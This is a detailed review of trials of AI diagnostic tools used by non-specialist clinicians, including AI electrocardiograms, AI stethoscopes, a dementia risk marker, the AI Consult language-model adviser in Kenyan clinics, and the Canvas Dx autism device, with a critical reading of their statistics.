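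*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* notes that clinicians in the two groups ordered echocardiograms about equally often. The software mainly changed which patients had the scan. This is good evidence that general practitioners will act on a reading they could not have made themselves, at least when someone follows up with them by email. It doesn't show that they can do without a specialist test, because the echocardiogram settled the diagnosis and a false alarm led to an unnecessary scan.

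In EAGLE, the software ran automatically on tracings that already existed, so the trial didn't depend on clinicians choosing to use the tool. The trial took place where echocardiograms were available, so it cannot show what the same alert would achieve in a clinic without them.

Two later trials also found more diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pools them with EAGLE and estimates that screening raises new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). But one of the later trials took place in Taiwanese hospitals and the other in Nigerian maternity care, so EAGLE is the only one of the three from general primary care. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that EAGLE was not designed to show whether the additional patients diagnosed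 lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

A trial of a similar idea produced a very different result. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised 205 British general practices. Clinicians in 96 practices received AI stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 practices continued as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes) and valve disease.

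After a year, practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than practices without it. The rate ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02, so an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely. The groups also did not differ in how often the diagnosis came through a hospital admission, which earlier detection should have made less common.

Clinicians did not use the device much. The 972 who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, reports in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker blames the extra steps the stethoscope added to a consultation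 and its poor connection to electronic records.

The British public first heard much more favourable results. At a conference in August 2025, the researchers reported that patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who were not. The ratio was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. These figures also appear in the final paper, but they do not compare the randomised groups.

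In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the difference. The researchers could link records for only about half of the patients examined with the device, and they matched those patients to patients from the other practices who had seen a clinician at least once. Under the trial's protocol, clinicians decided when to use the stethoscope. Doctors are more likely to use it when they already suspect heart trouble, and such patients would have more diagnoses even if the device did nothing. Matching on age and medical history removes some of this bias, but it cannot fully account for what made the doctor suspicious.

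Use of the stethoscope was low, but it is less certain that more use would have led to many more diagnoses. The trial's main outcome covered all types of heart failure, whereas the algorithm is designed to detect only a low ejection fraction and would not be expected to detect the types in which it is normal. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's post, puts the device's sensitivity in the trial at between 20% and 40%, which would mean it missed most of the cases it was meant to detect. He also says he could not find how the researchers had established who was really ill.

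*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites an earlier study whose results sound better. Among 2,960 American adults, an AI stethoscope had a negative predictive value of 98% for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, but that figure means little unless we know how many of the adults had an ejection fraction that low.

EAGLE and TRICORDER may have used related software. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the developers of EAGLE's algorithm had licensed it for hand-held devices to Eko, the company that made TRICORDER's stethoscope. The trials differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including the type of tracing and the patients. But the EAGLE software worked on a test that clinicians were already ordering and sent them reminders, while TRICORDER depended on a busy doctor remembering to pick up an extra device. Clinicians seem much more likely to still be using a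 tool set up like EAGLE's after a year of ordinary practice.

A second stethoscope study avoided the problem by having trained study coordinators, rather than general practitioners, use the device. They examined 357 people aged 50 or over in primary care. According to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for moderate-to-severe valve disease, compared with 46.2% for a traditional one. Specificity fell from 95.6% to 86.9%. Only 13 people had audible valve disease, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases instead of 6, with about 30 more false alarms. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer. The study supports the claim that the device can detect more valve disease than a clinician with an ordinary stethoscope, but it cannot show whether general practitioners would use the device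 or act on its results.

### A dementia alert that needed company

In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) tested a "passive digital marker", a machine-learning algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of dementia from their existing health record, without a device or a new test. In earlier work, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% at a slightly lower cut-off.

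The trial covered 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis. The researchers randomised three clinics to usual care and three to the marker alone. At the remaining three, patients were also invited to fill in a ten-question form about their memory, mood and daily life, which takes less than three minutes. A positive result from either tool went to the clinician's electronic inbox, with the main reasons for it and a recommendation to refer the patient to a memory clinic.

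| | Usual care | Marker alone | Marker and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Had tests that could be part of a dementia assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The marker alone had no detectable effect on diagnoses (adjusted odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.11). With the questionnaire, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than in usual care (5% to 64% higher).

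Based on the paper's own numbers, the questionnaire does not seem to have found the extra patients. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients (20.7%) completed it, and the diagnosis rate was at least as high among those whose clinicians had no questionnaire to look at. Clinicians diagnosed 290 of the 1,825 patients who did not complete it (15.9%) and, by subtraction, 65 of the 476 who did (13.7%).

Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made clinicians trust the marker more. It may also have reminded clinicians or their patients to bring up memory problems. Alternatively, the clinics may have differed from the start, since there were only three in each group and they ranged from 27 patients to 1,131. The trial also had no group with the questionnaire alone, so nobody knows whether the software contributed to the increase.

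In every group, patients whom the marker flagged were more likely to be diagnosed, even in the usual-care clinics, where clinicians never saw its results. The marker therefore carried some information, which suggests that the marker alone failed because clinicians did not act on it. Either they did not read the message or they were not persuaded by it, and the trial cannot show which. They may also have learned little from the marker, since it draws on records that they and their colleagues had written.

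A shortage of specialists is a less likely explanation here. Alerts in both AI groups recommended the same memory clinic, and the group with the questionnaire still had more assessments. But many of those assessments were blood tests or brain scans that doctors may have ordered for other reasons.

Some of the additional diagnoses may also be wrong. The researchers counted codes in the health record, including codes for mild cognitive impairment, and did not have specialists re-examine the patients. Boustani and colleagues acknowledge that the US Preventive Services Task Force has found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older people for cognitive impairment.

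### Melanoma and glaucoma

Studies of a melanoma app and a glaucoma tool measured accuracy in real clinics but not what general practitioners did differently as a result.

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2024) tested a smartphone app on 253 skin lesions in Swedish primary care. The app's area under the curve was 0.960, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen melanoma from the study higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion 96% of the time. According to the manufacturer's press release, *Sensitivity and specificity values were 95% and 85%* (PR Newswire, 2024), the app correctly flagged 95% of melanomas and correctly cleared 85% of harmless lesions at its chosen threshold.

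A doctor was already worried about every lesion in the study, so it cannot show how the app handles melanomas that a general practitioner would have dismissed, which is where general practitioners most need help. Jain and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high for this reason, and because the researchers did not verify all the lesions in the same way.

The app would also raise many more false alarms if doctors used it on every skin lesion. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 ordinary lesions are melanomas. With the figures from the press release, the app would flag nearly all 5 and about 149 harmless ones, so roughly 3% of its positive results would be correct. AJMC's *AI based smartphone app proves reliable in diagnosis of melanoma* quotes the researchers' warning against using such an app "thoughtlessly on all of a patient's skin lesions". They say it might be useful for mildly suspicious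 lesions that a doctor would otherwise just monitor.

Contrary to the press release, the trial did not show that AI significantly improves melanoma detection rates. Every lesion went through the standard work-up whatever the app's result, so the app had no chance to improve detection. This design protected patients, but the study cannot show whether doctors would use the app, act on its result or have anywhere to send the patient. The researchers have called for a randomised trial and plan a study in several countries that compares using the app with not using it.

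Prospective evidence from elsewhere does not fill the gap. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of AI and of dermatologists working with and without it. According to EMJ's summary, *AI-Assisted Melanoma Diagnosis Matches Dermatologists*, performance was comparable across 11 studies, but there were doubts about their quality. A tool that matches dermatologists on their own patients could still do worse on patients seen by general practitioners.

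In the Australian glaucoma study, Jan and colleagues recruited 414 people in two general practices, but the software could analyse photographs from only 277 of them (66.9%). Among those 277, its sensitivity was 65.0% and its specificity 94.6%.

If unusable photographs are as common in people with glaucoma as in everyone else, the software classifies 67 of every 100 people with the disease and flags only about 43. The real figure may be lower, because older people have both more glaucoma and more cataracts, which can make photographs unusable. Referring everyone without a usable photograph would raise the 43 to about 76, but a third of all the people screened would then need an eye examination only because their photographs were unusable.

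The study did find people who might otherwise have gone unnoticed, since 18 of the 161 participants with no earlier diagnosis had results that pointed to glaucoma requiring referral. The software's report went to the general practitioner for the consultation, which at least shows the tool can fit into a visit. Catherine Jan, who led the study, says in CERA's *Innovative AI glaucoma screening tool recognised at Premier's Awards* that "only an eyecare provider" can make the final diagnosis. No eyecare provider checks a negative result, and the tool's sensitivity is 65%, so a general practitioner should not use a negative result to reassure a patient who has other reasons for an eye examination.

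### When there is nobody to refer to

None of these studies tested what happens to a flagged patient when specialists are scarce, although scarcity is a common argument for giving the tools to general practitioners. TRICORDER might have come closest, because its protocol included practices in rural North Wales as well as London. But the British Heart Foundation says all the participating practices were in North West London and lists Wales among the places the researchers plan to go next.

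Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Algorithm to Care* that many people who need further examination for glaucoma may never complete the referral. They also warn that indiscriminate screening can fill clinics with people who did not need to come, which does the most harm where specialists are already scarce.

A general practitioner with no specialist to call would put patients at risk by treating them on the software's result alone. In the stethoscope trial, two-thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or a heart scan. A doctor who skipped those tests and prescribed heart-failure drugs to everyone flagged would treat two people without the disease for each one who had it.

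## Language models as advisers to non-specialists

A melanoma app or a heart-tracing alert helps a general practitioner assess one disease. A clinical officer in Nairobi may see a feverish infant, a man with back pain and a woman with a bladder infection within half an hour, and would need a different tool of this kind for each. A large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, can comment on all three cases because it works from written notes on any condition.

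### One model for every disease

A retinal classifier detects one disease in one kind of image, using a threshold that its developer has set. A language model usually has no such threshold. Its developer instead explains what counts as serious in a written instruction (a prompt), often with a few examples. Rewording the prompt is a bit like moving a threshold, but it is hard to predict how many more alerts will result, or for which diseases.

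A single sensitivity figure cannot describe such a tool either. The same model might detect nearly every missing blood-pressure reading but only half the cases of meningitis. Researchers would have to measure sensitivity separately for each disease, and most diseases are too rare in primary care for that. The main studies have instead used physicians' ratings of clinicians' notes or counts of patients who did badly, and these two measures can give different results.

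The model also depends on what the clinician has written. It cannot detect a heart murmur that nobody listened for, whereas a camera records a lesion even if the nurse doesn't notice it. At best, the model can point out that a heart examination is missing from the notes.

### How AI Consult interrupts

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own, often with no specialist to ask. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. Penda's software, AI Consult, advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

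Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the tool works:

1. The officer fills in the patient's electronic record, which has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.
2. Whenever she finishes one of these fields and moves on, the record sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and information about what Penda's clinics can offer.
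3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and something to consider doing, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before she can continue.
5. If she changes her plan after a red alert, the model checks it again. She can also leave the plan as it is.

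The officer can therefore overrule any of the advice, and she never has to open yellow alerts, including the one about the infant's heart.

Penda's first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically. Penda first considered having it check the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

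Penda wanted a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, much like a rule for rejecting ungradable photographs. But early versions of the prompt also triggered red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that officers at a busy clinic could not realistically fill, so Penda made the instructions more lenient.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for about half of the officers at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

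The main results come from the last seven weeks, after a month in which officers got used to the software. The last two columns of the table show how often the physicians found an error when AI Consult's final verdict on that part of the visit was green or red. Those columns include visits handled by officers without the tool, for whom the software ran in the background without showing its verdicts.

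| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Errors after a final green | Errors after a final red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 | 15% | 33% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 | 31% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 | 21% | 46% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 | 34% | 68% |

These figures imply that officers made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. The tool helped, but nearly half of the patients in the AI group still received treatment that the physicians judged to be flawed.

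Care that AI Consult marks green can still contain errors. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where it had no remaining objection to the treatment. For tests, its colours had no detectable relationship with whether there was an error.

The physicians' ratings were not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They did not know which group a visit came from, so their disagreement should not favour either group.

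More seriously, the physicians rated notes rather than care. An officer who asks about allergies but does not record the answer appears to have made an error. AI Consult encourages longer notes, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where fuller notes would make the most difference. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was important.

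The results also depended heavily on persuading officers to use the advice. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not officers could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic officers as coaches and told each officer how often she left alerts unresolved compared with her peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. This change and the repeated emails in the EAGLE heart trial suggest that clinicians act on software's advice more often when someone follows up.

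Among officers who used the tool, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes initially received a red verdict also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom's team thinks the officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning how to write notes that the software would not mark red.

These benefits came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. It was also unclear whether patients felt better. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for follow-up calls about a week later. Among those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

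### The randomised trial

Penda's clinics then took part in a trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

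The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know the patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
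|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

In the first row, the AI group had slightly more failures but a lower adjusted odds ratio. This can happen because the odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly. At one clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients were in the AI group, and at another, only 90 of 675 were. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI-group patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

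Adjusting was therefore sensible, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported by Michigan Public comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and Michigan Public correctly adds that the decrease was not statistically significant.

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (28% to 136%) and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan (25% to 134%). The trial confirmed the earlier finding with a separate panel of Kenyan physicians. But officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the better-rated notes may contain the software's wording.

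Improvement was harder to find in specific decisions. Officers with AI Consult did no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or at diagnosing malnutrition in children. For high blood pressure, the confidence interval is consistent with at most a small increase in new diagnoses. Officers with AI Consult also classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu's team suggests that the software had recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes. These results give little support to the hope that a general adviser would also work as a screening tool for common undiagnosed diseases.

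Patients in the AI group spent an average of $3.71 on antibiotics, compared with $3.85 in the other group. After adjustment, the saving was 15 cents (4 to 25 cents), while GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient. The saving could therefore cover the cost of running the model, though this comparison excludes the cost of building the tool into the record system and training staff. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. Among patients with fever, officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics about equally often, so the saving may come from choosing cheaper drugs.

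### Good advice that officers ignored

The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They rated 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% plainly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, officers seem to have ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

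This review did not include green ticks. Like an accuracy study that examines only positive results, it can show how often red alerts were wrong but not how often a dangerous prescription received a green tick. The 2025 study did find such failures. Three of the 12 patient safety reports during that study described cases in which AI Consult had not suggested a safer alternative, including one in which a pregnant woman received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester.

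Two of the reports concerned deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after treatment by an officer who did not have the tool. The software, running silently, had raised several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda found no case in which the software's advice had caused harm.

The trial's researchers judged that none of its serious adverse events were related to the tool. This is reassuring about frequent or obvious harm, but the interval for hospital admission or death includes nearly a doubling of the odds. Agweyu's team calls the tool "safe" but also warns that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

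### Why 14 days may be too short

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for an advice tool. Its odds ratio makes a reduction of more than about 45% unlikely, but a separate estimate in absolute terms ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. With a starting rate of only about 20 per 1,000, 13 fewer would cut failures by more than half, so the trial does not firmly rule out the halving it was designed to detect. It does make a substantial increase in failures unlikely.

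A realistic benefit could be much smaller. The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevents about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within 14 days, the tool would reduce failures from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting that reduction would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

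Most errors in primary care do little harm within two weeks because many of the illnesses get better by themselves. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. Other errors do harm later, and the trial would record a patient as a success even if untreated high blood pressure caused a stroke years afterwards.

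Some good decisions may look like failures. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An officer who rightly refuses antibiotics for a cold may therefore leave the patient less satisfied, and the patient may come back a few days later with the same cough.

Penda was also a difficult place to show an improvement. It already audited its officers' work, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The first study ended four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult only weeks earlier. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

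All of this explains how a real benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it is not evidence of one. The ratings may only reflect better notes, and the lack of improvement in specific decisions fits that explanation well.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Agweyu's team expects newer ones to reason better. A better model could produce fewer mistaken alerts and misleading green ticks, but it would not necessarily make officers act on the alerts. Officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although the physicians considered nearly all of them sound.

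### Actors and written cases

Language models look much stronger in simulations. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient itself, then proposes diagnoses and a plan. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the original text-only version, which used Google's PaLM 2, with actors playing patients.

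A later version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, can also interpret images. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 19 primary care physicians from India and Canada, using 105 scenarios written around electrocardiograms, clinical documents and photographs of skin conditions. For each scenario, the same actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actor uploaded the image when asked for it.

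Specialists then read the transcripts and proposed diagnoses, also without knowing who had produced them. They rated AMIE higher on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy. This carefully blinded comparison suggests that a language model can ask useful questions and combine the answers with an image.

But text chat suits a language model better than a physician, who normally sees and examines the patient. The researchers also chose skin photographs and heart tracings that were hard to label, then wrote a history for each. They acknowledge that these histories may not match what the real patients would have said. If a written history points to the official diagnosis more clearly than a real patient would, both the model and the physicians have an easier task than in a clinic.

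An actor with the script on screen can answer every question clearly, whereas real patients forget when a symptom started, misunderstand the question or leave out the drug they bought at a market. An actor also cannot have the murmur that Njeri heard in the infant's chest. Nobody in a simulation takes the treatment, so a simulation cannot show whether patients get better.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) extended AMIE to treatment over several visits. According to Omnicuris, a medical education site, AMIE performed at least as well as primary care physicians in managing disease scenarios over time and reasoning about medicines. The patients were again simulated, so the result does not show whether real patients would take the medicines or return for the next visit.

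Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, diagnoses written cases by having a language model play several roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the leading theory. Microsoft tested it in 2025 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts each case with a short summary and has to request every further detail or test from another language model that has the full case. In the 2025 results, the most accurate version, which used OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged about 20% on a subset. The peer-reviewed version of the study followed in October 2026.

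That gap is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The physicians were mostly generalists, working without colleagues, reference books or internet searches on cases that a journal had published because they were unusual. Every patient had something worth diagnosing, so the test could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Such false alarms would matter a great deal in primary care, where most patients have nothing serious.

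### Keeping a clinician's signature

With AI Consult, a non-specialist clinical officer signs off. She writes her own assessment before the software comments on it, which gives her a chance to form an independent opinion.

Google has tested the opposite order with a restricted version called g-AMIE, also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It takes the patient's history and drafts a summary, possible diagnoses and a plan, but may not give individual medical advice. A supervising primary care physician can edit the drafts and decides what to tell the patient. A pilot in Utah, by contrast, lets software handle some prescriptions without a physician.

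In a 2025 simulation with 60 scenarios, g-AMIE took better histories and drafted better plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who were also barred from giving advice during the consultation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who normally give advice and had little practice at withholding it. The supervisor who reviews g-AMIE's summary is a generalist, so this is physician oversight rather than specialist sign-off. If g-AMIE fails to ask about an important symptom, the supervisor may not be able to tell from the summary.

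The PreA chatbot instead writes a referral report for a specialist, after asking patients about their symptoms, making a preliminary diagnosis and suggesting tests. Tao, Zhou and Ding describe a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which its developers tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centres in China. Before seeing the specialist, patients used the chatbot alone, used it with help from staff, or did not use it.

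Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes with those who had not used it. A specialist who sees 60 patients a day would save about an hour and a quarter. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher, and patients found it easier to communicate. Results were equivalent with and without help from staff, which Tao and colleagues take as confirmation that PreA can work autonomously. However, PreA only took the history and prepared the referral, and every patient still saw a specialist.

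These outcomes do not show whether the specialists made better diagnoses. A shorter consultation could mean that the specialist no longer has to ask routine questions, or that she accepts the report too readily. The specialists also knew whether they had received a report, which may have influenced their ratings. Because the comparison group did not use PreA, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit a simple questionnaire would have achieved.

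## Autism diagnosis by primary care clinicians

Clinicians diagnose autism by comparing a child's behaviour and history with the criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). No blood test or scan can contradict the diagnosis, so a paediatrician who wrongly tells parents that their child is autistic may never find out. Clinical officers often learn within days that they have misjudged a fever, because the patient comes back worse.

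Diagnosing autism takes practice because it shares features with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, language delay and intellectual disability, and a child can have more than one of these. A short visit can also mislead the clinician, because some children behave differently in a clinic than at home (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*). The two assessments that specialists use most often are too long for a primary care appointment. A structured interview with the parents takes 2 to 2.5 hours, and a structured observation of the child takes 60 to 90 minutes or longer (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device into the ECHO Autism*). Clinicians need formal training for both.

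American primary care clinicians make only about 1% of autism diagnoses. A specialist can recognise autism at 18 to 24 months, but the average age at diagnosis in the United States is nearly five years. Some of the delay comes from waiting for specialists, but about 60% of children who fail an autism screening test in primary care get neither a diagnosis nor a referral, according to research that Megerian and colleagues cite.

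*Digital Health Technologies*, a coverage policy from the American insurer InStil Health, lists unnecessary treatment, stigma, and discrimination in education and employment among the harms of a false positive. A false negative can delay treatment past the early years, when it is most likely to help.

### How Canvas Dx reaches a result

The American company Cognoa makes Canvas Dx to help primary care clinicians diagnose autism or rule it out. FDA authorised it in 2021 for children aged 18 to 72 months whose caregiver or clinician is worried about their development. Clinicians have to use it alongside their own judgement. FDA (2022) later placed autism diagnosis aids in class II, which requires them to meet special controls.

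The process has five steps:

1. The caregiver answers 18 or 21 multiple-choice questions in a smartphone app, depending on the child's age. This takes about five minutes.
2. The caregiver films two videos of the child playing or interacting at home, each between 90 seconds and five minutes long, and uploads them.
3. A trained human analyst watches the videos and answers 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour, without seeing anyone else's answers.
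4. The clinician observes the child, in person or by video call, and answers 13 or 15 questions.
5. The software combines all the answers and returns a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

The algorithm in the last step uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts children with a series of questions, such as whether a child makes eye contact and then whether she plays pretend games. Developers train many small trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors, and add up their outputs. Cognoa trained its algorithm on the records of thousands of children with and without autism.

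The software defers when the combined score falls between two thresholds. Cognoa set these thresholds to keep the positive predictive value above 65% and the negative predictive value above 85%, minimums it had worked out with FDA. A product could therefore meet these minimums even if about a third of its positive results were wrong.

### The people who score the videos

The algorithm works from the analyst's answers and does not analyse the videos. Analysts need a master's degree in a field such as psychology or speech-language pathology and at least five years' experience with autistic children. Before they start, they must score a set of unfamiliar videos well enough for the software to meet its minimum predictive values, and they must recertify every year.

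Each result uses 64 answers, of which the analyst provides 33 for children under four and 28 for older children. About half of the software's information therefore comes from someone who has probably worked with many more autistic children than the paediatrician has. Canvas Dx mainly makes more efficient use of specialist expertise rather than replacing it. An analyst takes about 11 minutes per child, and could score about 11 children in the two hours a specialist needs for a single parent interview.

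The accuracy results below apply only to Canvas Dx with analysts of this standard. Megerian and colleagues want future versions to rely less on human analysts, which would make the product easier to expand. But such a version would be a substantially different product, and Cognoa would need to test it on new children.

### The trial behind the authorisation

Megerian and colleagues enrolled 711 children in six American states. Only 425 completed the study, partly because COVID-19 closed nine of the 14 sites. A specialist with more than five years' experience of diagnosing autism examined each child. A second specialist then reviewed the child's history, the examination findings and a video of part of the visit. If the two disagreed, a third decided. These are the software's results compared with the specialists' diagnoses:

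| Software result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

The positive predictive value was 80.8% (95% confidence interval 70.3% to 88.8%) and the negative predictive value was 98.3% (90.6% to 100%). In its 2021 announcement, FDA reported false positives in 15 of 303 children without autism, or about 5%. Those 15 children made up about one in five of the 78 positive results.

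The reported sensitivity of 98.4% leaves out the indeterminate results. The software gave a positive result for only 63 of the 122 autistic children, or 51.6%. Megerian's team says that sensitivity would fall to this level, and specificity to 18.5%, without the indeterminate option. But those figures count every indeterminate result as an error, and software that had to give a positive or negative result would presumably classify some of those children correctly.

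The reference standard was also uncertain. The specialist who examined the child and the one who reviewed the case disagreed about 21% of the children. The third specialist sided with the reviewer slightly more often than with the examiner, so the examiner was outvoted in about one case in eight. In a third of the software's false positives, one specialist had thought the child was autistic.

The software's positive results may be less reliable in girls than in boys. In girls, 12 of 20 positive results were correct, compared with 51 of 58 in boys. The researchers reported no difference between the sexes because the confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers compared many subgroups, so the difference could still be due to chance, but Cognoa should check it in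 a larger sample.

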